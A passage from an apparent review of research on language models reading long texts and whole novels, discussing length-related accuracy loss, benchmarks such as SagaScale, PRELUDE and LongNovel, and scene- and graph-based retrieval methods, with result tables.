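To check whether models were simply failing to find the facts, they replaced the irrelevant text with alternating copies of the two key paragraphs until the input was long enough. The needed facts then appeared throughout the input. Accuracy still declined with length, although for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it declined less than with irrelevant text. A prompt that repeats a paragraph a dozen times is strange, and that alone could have confused the weaker models.

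When the added text was irrelevant, models failed partly because they had trouble finding the facts they needed. When Levy and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, models left out one or both facts more often as the input grew, and the odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when they left a fact out. Longer inputs also led some models to answer "false" too often, to reply that there was not enough information, or to give the answer before the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy, but its benefit grew with length only for GPT-4.

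### When the model can recite the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used a stricter check. They split ordinary problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the evidence followed by the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate request, they told the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only a perfect copy.

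Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, as many as in the short versions, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 points lower. The model could therefore retrieve the evidence when told to. Du and colleagues tested recitation and answering separately, though, so the result doesn't quite show that the model retrieved the evidence when answering.

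To remove distracting content, they first replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, a model is given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly works out that x2 is 100, but then outputs that x2 is unknown and x3 can't be found.

Next they masked the filler so that the model could not use it at all. Only the evidence and the question remained visible, as in the short version, but they were still 30,000 tokens apart. Masking was possible only with the two open-weight models. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. The filler was masked for the open-weight models and consisted of blank spaces for the closed ones.

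| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 | 68.3 → 65.2 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

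For the two small models, this is strong evidence that longer inputs can reduce performance even when the model does not have to search for the relevant information. The effect was mostly small for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and in one case Gemini improved. Du and colleagues also tested a Claude model, but its printed results are identical for two unrelated tasks, which is probably a mistake. They did not run a recitation test on the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite evidence from long inputs.

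The experiment suggests a simple remedy, which is to have the model copy out the relevant evidence and then give it only that copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained about 2 to 4 points on a RULER task that requires finding answers in a set of documents. For a novel, the method depends on the model identifying what to copy. It may leave out a bayonet wound, for example, if it hasn't yet identified the wound as fatal.

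### Position, distraction and wording

The position of the evidence may explain part of these declines. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, models generally did best when the two facts were next to each other, often with both at the end, and some did worst when the facts were in the middle. GPT-4 also did worse on the middle of novels in NovelQA. But position can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell with length wherever the facts were. Du and colleagues put the evidence directly before the question, with all the blank spaces ahead of it, and still found drops of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

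Newer models also cover novels unevenly when they summarise them. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise 150 novels, then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The models' summaries gave more space to the ends of the books than Wikipedia's plot summaries did. Because the study compares emphasis rather than accuracy, the models may have made less use of earlier chapters, or they may have favoured endings.

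Distracting passages are another likely cause, and the one that seems most relevant to novels. Levy and colleagues found that, for most models, extracts from unrelated books did more harm than irrelevant paragraphs resembling the key ones, which was the opposite of what they expected. However, they had left out any similar paragraph that mentioned the people in the question, and those are the paragraphs that cause confusion in a novel.

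A transformer may also have trouble with irrelevant text that resembles nothing in the question. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* cites Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, who explains that a model has to divide its attention across all the tokens it receives. In a standard attention head, the weights on all the tokens add up to 1. If one useful token has a relevance score of $s$ and $n$ others have a score of 0, the useful token's weight is

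$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

With $s=10$, the weight is 0.88 among 3,000 other tokens and 0.14 among 130,000. Real models have many heads and can learn sharper scores, so this only illustrates how harmless text could drown out the evidence through quantity alone.

The problem is worse when the question and the evidence share few words, because the model has less to go on when it scores each token. NoLiMa is a test that avoids literal matches between the two. The Decoder reports that even reasoning models did much worse on it as the text grew, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on questions like the one about Helsinki.

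Distraction and divided attention cannot explain the results with masked text, because the models had nothing else to attend to. Du and colleagues suggest that the models' training included too few examples of tokens so far apart. This could also explain why the closed models' results were steadier, if their developers trained them on more long texts. In line with this, *LongBench Pro* compared 46 models and found that training for long contexts improved scores more than increasing model size did. Hamilton and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores on novels rose with model size, but they compared only seven models, and the larger ones may also have had more long-context training.

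### Results that newer models have overtaken

The strongest models no longer show the losses seen at 3,000 tokens in 2024. On Fiction.liveBench, whose questions are harder than the ones Levy and colleagues used, o3 made no mistakes on any version up to 8,000 tokens. Du and colleagues found large drops in two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, but GPT-4o was already much steadier. Later models have also improved on other long-context tests. Gemini 3 Pro set a record on MRCR v2 in Google's own tests, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

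Small open-weight models still have trouble. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors in summaries of novels, where guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-8B scored 0.57 with 16,000 tokens of text and 0.48 with 100,000. Its score at the shortest length was already so close to guessing that the test can't show how much the extra text hurt.

The best models in *NovelHopQA* and *Too Long, Didn't Model*, which were o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, are all more than a year old, and the 4- to 6-point drop from doubling the text may have shrunk since. *NovelHopQA* reports a larger drop between a few hundred tokens and 64,000, which could remain even if a model no longer lost points when the text doubled.

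## 2025 and 2026: Reasoning models on full novels

By mid-2025, several models could take in a million tokens, more than almost any novel contains. *SagaScale*, from January 2026, compares reading a whole novel with searching it, on the same questions. It has 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones more than 320,000, four to five times the NarrativeQA average.

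### Questions written from encyclopedia pages

As in NarrativeQA, the questions are based on plot summaries, but here a language model wrote the questions. The researchers took the plot and character sections of each novel's page on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. They searched the novel for passages related to each section, then had DeepSeek-R1 write questions from the section and the passages. They told it to write questions that each drew on several passages and could be answered with a number, a name or a short phrase. The tested models are not given the encyclopedia page, so a question can require an overview of the plot that they have to build themselves.

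DeepSeek-R1 wrote 11,584 questions, and the researchers discarded about 90% of them. They kept a question only if GPT-4o could confirm its answer on the web. They then used the number of Google results to remove questions that few people would ask, such as which direction travellers must take between two places in *The Roots of the Mountains*. Finally, they had four strong models try to answer without the book and dropped every question that any of them got right, which removed more questions than any other step.

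One of the remaining questions asks what event leads an engine driver to let Toad escape after Toad confesses who he is. The answer given is "passing through a tunnel". In the novel, *The Wind in the Willows* (which the paper labels *Oliver Twist*), the driver decides to help before they reach the tunnel. The tunnel makes the escape possible but doesn't explain the driver's decision, so the question doesn't distinguish a direct cause from an enabling event.

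The researchers sorted the questions into ten types, including reasons, events and times, but did not report scores for each type. They released the verdict on every answer, so anyone could calculate the missing scores. Even the "temporal" questions are about when something happened or how long it lasted, not the order of events.

### A few passages, repeated searches or the whole book

Each model answered in three ways. In the simplest, a search compared the question with 512-token passages of the novel and gave the model the three best matches. In agentic retrieval, the model wrote up to eight search queries of its own and received three passages for each. In long-context reading, it received the whole book. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts closely matched the researchers' on a sample of 100.

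The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for models that could take in every book, along with a no-book control.

| Model | No book | Three passages | Up to eight searches | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 5.2 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 5.8 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
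| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

Claude Opus 4 with reasoning had the best agentic score of any model, 64.8%. Four of the five rows above show higher scores with the whole book. The comparison puts the simplest method at a disadvantage because its three passages total about 1,500 tokens, or 0.6% of a typical English novel in the test. Eight searches can return about 12,300 tokens, or about 5%. In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 17% of each book.

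Models still answered nearly half the questions using only three passages. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to write questions that draw on several parts of the text, but many evidently need only a little of it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can find information in a long novel, but weaker evidence that it can reason about the novel as a whole.

Failure to find the evidence also limited the simplest method. Every model received the same three passages for a given question, and the models were all right or all wrong on 66.7% of the questions. The outcome apparently depended more often on the passages than on the model. Of the questions that every model missed with three passages, 72.6% were answered correctly by at least one model when models could search repeatedly. That figure is generous, since a question counted if only one of 16 attempts by different models and settings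 succeeded.

### Right answers in the wrong format

For models with smaller context windows, a fair comparison includes only the books that fit. On those books, reading the whole text beat agentic retrieval by an average of 4.4 points. However, six of the 14 models and settings did worse with the whole book, and most of these six had trouble following a simple instruction about how to mark their final answer.

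The last column below estimates accuracy on readable answers alone, assuming that unreadable ones counted as wrong. Each model was tested on its own set of books, so the rows are not comparable.

| Model | Up to eight searches (%) | Whole book (%) | Unreadable whole-book answers (%) | Whole book, readable answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 31.1 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 26.7 | 73.4 |
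| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 61.4 | 55.2 | 26.2 | 74.8 |
| o4-mini | 64.1 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 12.4 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 64.8 | 74.3 | 1.4 | 75.4 |

With this correction, only o4-mini in the table still does better by searching. The estimate is too high if models lost the format mainly on questions they couldn't answer. But Claude Opus 4 rarely broke the format when it used reasoning, and its score with reasoning is close to its corrected score without reasoning, which supports the estimate. As in the 2026 test of event order, part of what looks like poor comprehension is a failure to format the answer correctly. This failure is still an effect of length, because the models forget the instruction after 150,000 tokens of fiction, but it is different from misreading the plot.

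### Half a million tokens and more

The researchers report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed stable at every length up to a million tokens, while that of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined. The evidence for the longest books is limited. The researchers' list of books has only eight novels above 512,000 tokens, although their table of lengths lists 21. The longest, *Les Misérables*, has about 808,000 tokens. The eight novels have 141 questions in total, 55 of them about Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy.

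The graph is also cumulative, so each point covers all the books up to that length. The 141 questions are an eighth of the test. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had done ten points worse on them than on the rest, the final point on the graph would have been only 1.3 points lower. Its overall score of 79.6% on books of this size is still impressive, but it could have lost some accuracy on the longest ones without the graph showing it.

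The declines of the other models are also hard to interpret. When models read the full text, accuracy was 6.3 points higher on novels under 128,000 tokens than on the whole test. When the model received only three passages found by search, the difference was 6.8 points, even though the amount of text was always the same. Search could be more likely to pick the wrong passages in a longer book, which could explain that drop. But longer novels may also have harder questions, and if so, that would explain part of the drop with the full text too.

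### Knowing when to stop searching

Agentic retrieval adds a decision that the other methods lack, because the model has to judge when it has found enough. The researchers offer a simple calculation. Suppose that after each search a model answers correctly with probability $a$, answers wrongly with probability $e$, and otherwise searches again. With no limit on searches, its accuracy is

$$a\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(1-a-e)^i=\frac{a}{a+e}$$

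A model with $a=0.2$ and $e=0.1$ ends up right two-thirds of the time. If it guesses more readily and $e$ rises to 0.2, it is right only half the time, because each wrong answer ends a search that might have succeeded. With a single search, the extra guesses don't lower the score, since a wrong answer and no answer score the same.

The calculation assumes that a model learns nothing from one search to the next, although such learning is the main reason to search repeatedly. The scores loosely fit the calculation. With three passages, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on 39.7% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 12.3% for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, and their agentic scores were 50.1% and 64.8%. Across all the models, those with lower rates of wrong answers tended to have higher agentic scores (a rank correlation of 0.6). Claude Opus 4 is also stronger in other ways, so caution can't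 explain all of the difference between its agentic score and GPT-4.1 mini's.

### What the filters did to the questions

Models scored at most 11.7% without the book, so memory explains little of the 79.6%. One round of filtering didn't remove every question a model could answer without the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four filter models, so it had missed every remaining question once, but it got 10.4% of them right on another attempt.

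Removing the questions that models could answer from memory probably made the test harder than an ordinary set of questions about the same novels, because famous plot turns are the easiest to recall. It may also have raised the share of faulty questions. When the answer key is wrong, a model that remembers the book correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in. The researchers checked 100 of the final questions and found five that were not fully correct, which is compatible with an error rate of about 2% to 11%. At 5%, a perfect reader might score around 95%, about 15 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

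The newest model in the test dates from June 2025, so all of them are older than the strongest models now available.

### Backstories that may contradict the book

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an invented episode from a character's life before the novel starts and asks whether it is consistent with the book. Questions about a book usually name an event or detail to look for, but these episodes give much less help with where to begin. The dataset has 795 episodes covering 40 characters from 13 Chinese and foreign novels. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o generated the episodes, and four people who knew the books well judged them, taking about ten minutes over each.

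Some contradictions depend on time. One backstory for Faria, the old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, fails because he was arrested while Napoleon was still emperor, and a reader has to compare that date with the later return of the Bourbon kings. Others depend on motive. In a Narnia example from the prompt, the Lady of the Green Kirtle sends Eustace to find a lost prince and kill the serpent that enslaved him. She is the serpent, so she would have no reason to send him.

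Some items don't test events in this way, because annotators also marked a backstory as contradictory if it didn't suit the book's style, such as a general learning magic in the largely realistic *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The claim that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of a book also requires care, because that figure matches the share left after removing the 94 items that a single detail contradicts. It therefore includes every consistent backstory, even those unrelated to the plot. Of the 361 contradictory backstories, 74% conflict with more than one detail.

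Three people who knew the books judged 100 of the items and reached a macro-F1 of 81.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the full set, 65.1, without being given any of the text. Giving models 40 passages, about 20,000 tokens in all, helped some and hurt others. GPT-4o's score rose from 57.8 to 62.9, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 60.7.

Models given passages often found contradictions where there were none. In *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, a martial arts novel by Louis Cha, a flashback shows Murong Bo's mother training him harshly to restore their dynasty. In one backstory, she urges the same cause on her deathbed. A model rejected this backstory on the grounds that such ambitions passed from father to son. Yu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's failure to recognise that the flashback was about Murong Bo's childhood. GPT-4o showed a similar bias on NoCha, rejecting most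 true claims when given only five excerpts.

The evaluation also covered explanations. People gave both the right answer and valid reasons for 79% of the items, while the systems checked this way did so for 43% to 51%. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web in several steps, did best. It gave the right answer for only 63% of the items, but its score dropped the least when valid reasons were also required.

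Yu and colleagues conclude that models are poor at reasoning over long contexts, but no model in the study received a whole book. The books average about 408,000 tokens, so a 20,000-token set of passages is roughly a twentieth of one. The Gemini models could have taken in far more. The people they were compared with had read the novels, so the gap in scores reflects both weaker reasoning and missing evidence. Training on about 700 labelled items didn't close the gap. Qwen3-32B scored 60.5 with passages before training and 59.7 afterwards. However, training on labels for other backstories can't make up for pages that the search failed to find.

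In *PRELUDE*, putting the passages back into book order lowered GPT-4o's score slightly, from 62.9 to 60.1. This doesn't support the earlier suggestion by Karpinska and colleagues that GPT-4o did badly on global claims partly because its excerpts were out of order.

### Plot holes in short stories

Checking a story for consistency is difficult even when the whole text is in front of the model. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this with plot holes, which they define through the facts that are true in a story. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of those facts, then a fact $\phi$ is a continuity error when the others imply that it is false:

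$$\mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi\}\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\phi$$

In practice the reader also needs common sense, because stories leave a great deal unsaid.

The test's plot holes come from edited versions of old short stories. A language model splits a story into three acts, picks a fact from the first act, and rewrites the whole story as if that fact were false. Joining the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts produces the contradiction. For example, if the first act says a man is an only child, his brother might appear in the second. At least three people checked each edited story, and about 70% passed. The test has 207 of these stories and 207 unedited ones, averaging 731 words.

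A model must determine whether a story contains an error. In a stricter version, it must also identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. A program that always answers "no error" scores 0.50 on both measures.

| Reader | Error or not, short set | With location, short set | Error or not, longer set | With location, longer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
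| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the score of nine undergraduates studying English, who read 50 of the stories. The students scored far below the 97% that readers reached on single claims in NoCha, probably because nobody told them where to look. Their mistakes usually came from overlooking a detail and rarely from bad reasoning.

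The longer set has stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, averaging 2,703, and every model in the table did worse on it. These stories fit easily into any model's context window, so retrieval can't be the problem. The number of sentences that might contradict each other is a better explanation. A story 3.7 times as long has about 14 times as many pairs of sentences to compare, and a 100,000-word novel has nearly 19,000 times as many as a 731-word story. Answering a question about why a character did something requires far fewer comparisons, which is one reason to expect higher scores on questions than on plot holes. However, the longer set, unlike the shorter one, consists entirely of fairy tales, and models sometimes mistook magic for an error.

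More reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. On the short set, o1 scored 0.69 at high effort and 0.71 at low effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 0.66 to 0.73 with extended thinking but still scored below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often picked the wrong location for the plot hole and kept generating arguments for it.

Several of the models' mistakes concerned causes and time. The models mistook a character's pretended kindness for an inconsistency, lost track of who was still alive, or misjudged how much time had passed. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

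### Summaries that lose a cause

Models also introduce plot holes when they shorten a story. Ahuja and colleagues had several models summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for errors. It flagged 31% of the original tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. The rate for the originals shows that the detector raises many false alarms, so only the difference between the originals and the summaries means much. One summary includes a dragon's year-long sleep and his later chase of a prince, both of which are in the tale, but omits his brothers waking him, which makes the chase possible.

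*LongNovel* tests whether models can spot errors in summaries of much longer texts, taken from 29 Chinese novels and from chapters of English ones. The researchers designed eight types of error, including events in the wrong order, false causes and invented events. Some summaries contain a model's own mistakes, and others contain mistakes that a model inserted deliberately. The next table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on faulty summaries and its accuracy on sound ones. Guessing gives 0.5.

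| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |

The researchers describe a general decline with length, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows none. GPT-5.2's drop at the end of the range could be chance, since there were only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths. Training improved the small Qwen model's results by far more than they varied with length. The model was trained on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, and what it learned carried over to texts three times as long. Part of what it learned may be how to recognise the kinds of mistake that models insert, since the training and test summaries came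 from the same process.

The results are limited as evidence about event relations in two ways. The main scores combine all eight types of error, so they don't show whether false causes were harder to catch than wrong names. A model is also marked correct for calling a summary faulty even if it identifies the wrong sentence as the error. The researchers found that models rejected accurate summaries because they failed to connect a general statement with the specific actions it summarised. Answering a "why" question about a novel often requires making the same kind of connection.

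In *Attention Flows*, Hicke and colleagues tested several methods of matching sentences in novel summaries to chapters against 172 matches that two people made by hand for four novels. Matching by shared words had an F1 of 22, and matching by similarity of meaning, with a small search model, scored 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the summary and one chapter at a time, scored 88, and GPT-5.2 scored 83.

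The two simple methods were at a disadvantage because they could assign each sentence to only one chapter, but the gap is still large. It matters for book-length question answering, where a search often starts from the wording of a plot summary. A model that reads a chapter can usually recognise the events that a summary sentence describes, even when a similarity score fails to match the two. But reading every chapter for every question would be expensive. The novels in the study average 32 chapters, so each question would take an average of 32 requests before the model began to answer it.

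## Searching and mapping a novel instead of reading it straight through

A system can read a novel once in advance, record what happens, and consult that record for each question instead of rereading every chapter. Several research groups argue that novels need such a record, covering scenes, events and the links between them, because the text often leaves the links unstated.

### Questions that link one passage to another

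Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early record of this type, called NARCO, in *Fine-Grained Modeling of Narrative Context*. NARCO is a graph that uses questions to link passages of up to 240 words. Each question arises from a later passage and concerns a cause or background given in an earlier one. In *Jacob's Ladder*, for example, the question of how Jacob was wounded could link the field hospital to the bayonet attack.

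GPT-4 wrote poor questions when asked for them directly. Some could be answered from the later passage alone, and others relied on connections that neither passage supported. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 first list details in the earlier passage that explain something in the later one, then turn each item into a question. ChatGPT then answered each question from the two passages joined together with no marked boundary. A question stayed in the graph only if the sentences supporting the answer came from the earlier passage.

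The ranker of 2021 judged each passage by its own words. With NARCO, the questions attached to a passage also count:

$$S_i=q\cdot v_i+\lambda\,\max_j\,(q\cdot e_{ij})$$

$q$, $v_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are lists of numbers representing the meaning of the reader's question, of passage $i$, and of the $j$-th linking question attached to that passage. The products are larger when two meanings are closer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the linking questions count. A passage can therefore rank highly because someone reading it would ask a question similar to the reader's.

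On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about stories of about 5,000 tokens, this raised accuracy from 41.0% to 46.0% for Llama 2 7B and from 61.6% to 64.0% for Llama 2 70B. ChatGPT went from 70.8% to 72.8% on a separate set of questions. The models received at most 1,500 tokens of each story, but any current model could process a whole story.

NARCO would be hard to extend to a novel, because a book of 100,000 words has at least 417 passages, which form almost 87,000 pairs. For search, Xu and colleagues linked only nearby passages, so a cause from much earlier in the book would have no link to its effect. They also point out that the graph can't represent a connection that depends on three passages together.

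### Splitting chapters into scenes

*Storyline Trees*, from June 2026, covers the whole book. Its basic unit is the scene, because a chapter may contain several plotlines and a passage of fixed length may cut an event in half. A language model receives each chapter with its sentences numbered and marks where every scene ends. A new scene starts when the time jumps, the setting changes or the point of view switches, but a small move, such as from the kitchen to the living room, doesn't count as a change of setting.

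Scenes average 465 tokens, and for each one the model also writes a title, a synopsis and a sentence or two on why the scene matters. For the scene in *Wuthering Heights* where Zillah rescues the narrator from the dogs, the model describes her as a rare figure of compassion in the book.

The top-down method gives the model all the scene descriptions in book order and has it name the major storylines, usually about seven. The model then gets the descriptions again, along with those storylines, and divides the storylines into narrower ones. The finished hierarchy has four levels and around 50 storylines. It isn't strictly a tree, because a narrow storyline can belong to more than one broad one.

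The bottom-up method groups scenes with similar meanings, has the model summarise each group, then groups the summaries, and continues until no useful grouping is left. The resulting trees have two to four times as many storylines, and a single plotline may be scattered across several groups.

### Asking for more scenes, or answering

The system first retrieves the 20 scenes whose original text best matches the question. The model receives these scenes, the question and the whole tree, and can either answer or name a storyline to look up further. If it names one, the system retrieves the 20 scenes that best match the storyline's title, adds any new ones to the collection, and lets the model choose again. After ten rounds, the model has to answer.

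In one worked example, the question is why the authorities summon two men, Petrina and Irimiás, in László Krasznahorkai's *Satantango*. The first 20 scenes include the pair waiting in a corridor to answer an accusation, but not the reason for it. The model searches for a broad storyline about their return, which doesn't help, and then for a narrower one about their humiliation in a government office. The second search brings up a scene in which a captain tells them that their absence has endangered a project, and the model answers correctly.

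To look for that scene, the system uses the storyline's title as a new search query and never follows a link from the storyline to the scenes below it. In practice the tree is a detailed table of contents from which the model can take search terms.

### What the tree added

*Storyline Trees* reports results on DetectiveQA, NovelQA and LiteraryQA. *DetectiveQA* (2024) has questions about the puzzles in "orthodox" detective novels in Chinese and English, which give the reader the same evidence as the detective. LiteraryQA is a cleaned version of part of NarrativeQA. The models answered in their own words, even where the original test is multiple choice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

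| Model and method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, whole book (cut to fit) | 30.9 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, copies exchanging notes | 32.7 | 45.7 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, one search for 20 scenes | 31.4 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, repeated search, no tree | 33.4 | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, bottom-up tree | 34.1 | 51.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, top-down tree | 35.9 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
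| Qwen3-235B, whole book (cut to fit) | 33.7 | 51.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, copies exchanging notes | 38.8 | 58.1 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, bottom-up tree | 39.6 | 59.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, top-down tree | 40.3 | 60.3 | 69.2 |

The top-down tree did best on every benchmark with both models. It led the strongest method that reads the book whole or in parts by 1.0 to 3.2 points. Only its two leads on NovelQA, of 2.7 and 2.2 points, were clearly larger than chance would explain. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater even for those two, because the significance test resampled questions individually, although all the questions about one novel depend on the same tree.

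Those significance tests also leave out the most informative comparison, repeated search without a tree, which came within about a point of the top-down tree on NovelQA. The choice of unit mattered more. The NovelQA score fell to 46.1% when the researchers built the tree from chapters instead of scenes, with about the same amount of text per round, and to about 45% when they split passages wherever the topic seemed to shift. Good scene boundaries may therefore have helped more on NovelQA than the map of storylines did.

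Returning 200 scenes instead of 20 from a single search did not improve results on NovelQA or LiteraryQA, and made them slightly worse on DetectiveQA.

The tree did help a good deal on LiteraryQA, where it beat repeated search by 6.2 points. The questions there come from plot summaries, and the tree is itself a kind of plot summary that the model can see throughout, so some of the gain may come from reading the storyline descriptions rather than from better searching. Adding the descriptions to the pool of scenes for a single search raised the score by 2.1 points, which fits this explanation. A test in which the model could read the tree but not use it to search would show how much of the gain comes from reading alone.

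The tree mostly helped the model find one relevant place in the book. It did much less for questions that require connecting several places, which is also not what the argument for mapping a novel would predict. Qwen3-30B with the tree scored 9.2 points higher than the copies exchanging notes on NovelQA's single-hop questions and 10.2 points higher on its detail questions, but 0.2 points lower on multi-hop ones. Excluding counting questions, which make up more than half of the multi-hop group, the multi-hop gain is still only about 1.3 points.

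### Early Hermione and late Hermione

A common way to map a text is to make one entry for each person that holds everything known about them. In fiction, this merges facts that were true at different times. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* gives the example of Hermione Granger in the first *Harry Potter* book, who scolds her classmates for breaking rules until they rescue her from a troll, and then helps them break rules. A merged entry mostly describes her earlier behavior, but a question about how she would react to a plan "after the troll incident" depends on her later behavior.

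The proposed remedy is an entity-event graph, which keeps every mention separate. A language model goes through the book passage by passage and lists the people, places and objects in each, with a one-sentence description of what they are like at that point. It lists the events separately. The system then links a mention $v$ to an event $e$ from the same passage when the name appears in the event's description:

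$$\mathcal{B}=\{(v,e)\;:\;\text{Name}(v)\subset\text{Desc}(e)\}$$

Hermione therefore has one entry as a strict first-year and others as a more pragmatic friend, each tied to what she was doing at the time. To answer a question, the system finds the closest mentions and events, adds whatever is linked to them, and sends that part of the graph and the matching passages to the reader. If several entries describe the same person, it ranks them by how well their events match the question.

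This separates a character's states but does not order them. The graph links events only within the same passage, and it has no standard label for "before" or "causes". To find Hermione's state after the troll incident, the system relies on the words "troll incident" matching an event description, much as an ordinary search would.

The accompanying test, ChronoQA, has causal questions and another 229 questions about whether an answer fits a character at a given point in the story. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and three other models graded them from 1 to 10. On its own, the entity-event graph averaged 6.71, slightly above ordinary retrieval at 6.60 and below LightRAG, an existing graph system, at 6.88. It scored highest, at 7.13, only when GPT-4o-mini first drafted an answer without the book and the system searched with both the draft and the question.

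With such a draft, versions of the graph had the highest scores in all eight categories, including causal questions. ChronoQA has no separate category for the order of events, so it can't show whether the graph helped with that. GPT-4o-mini has probably memorized some of *Harry Potter* and Sherlock Holmes, which supply most of the questions, so its draft may already contain the answer. Memorization doesn't fully explain the high scores, though, because the same kind of draft lowered LightRAG's score to about 5.7. The researchers suspect that drafts work better when each mention is anchored to its own event. The overall lead of a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale supports that idea only modestly.

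### Labelled causes in film scripts

Narrative Knowledge Weaver, a system that Tian and colleagues introduced in June 2026, records the causes and order of events. It groups events and interactions into episodes and labels the links between episodes as "causes", "precedes" or "elaborates". These labels can contradict each other, for example when two episodes are each labeled as the cause of the other. The system removes such loops by cutting the weakest link, then assembles the episodes into storylines. The model can search the original text, a graph of the characters, or the episodes.

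On STAGE, which has 5,010 questions about 151 film scripts, GPT-5.5 answered 69.8% correctly with this system and 62.2% with a good ordinary search. For Qwen3-235B, the scores were 70.1% and 60.6%. The two smallest models, with 8 billion parameters each, did slightly better with ordinary search. Tian and colleagues suggest that a model must be fairly capable to use several kinds of evidence together.

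A graph was not enough by itself, since GPT-5.5 scored only 47.8% with the graph-based LightRAG, well below its score with ordinary search. None of these scores measures how GPT-5.5 would do with the full script, though the scripts average about 27,500 words (or characters, for the Chinese ones), a small fraction of a current context window.

### Thirty detective novels and nine ways to answer

*Beyond Linear Context* (Fu, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether a graph helps with full novels. The test uses 234 four-option questions about 30 of the DetectiveQA novels. The same small model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters and reasoning switched off, answered every question under nine conditions.

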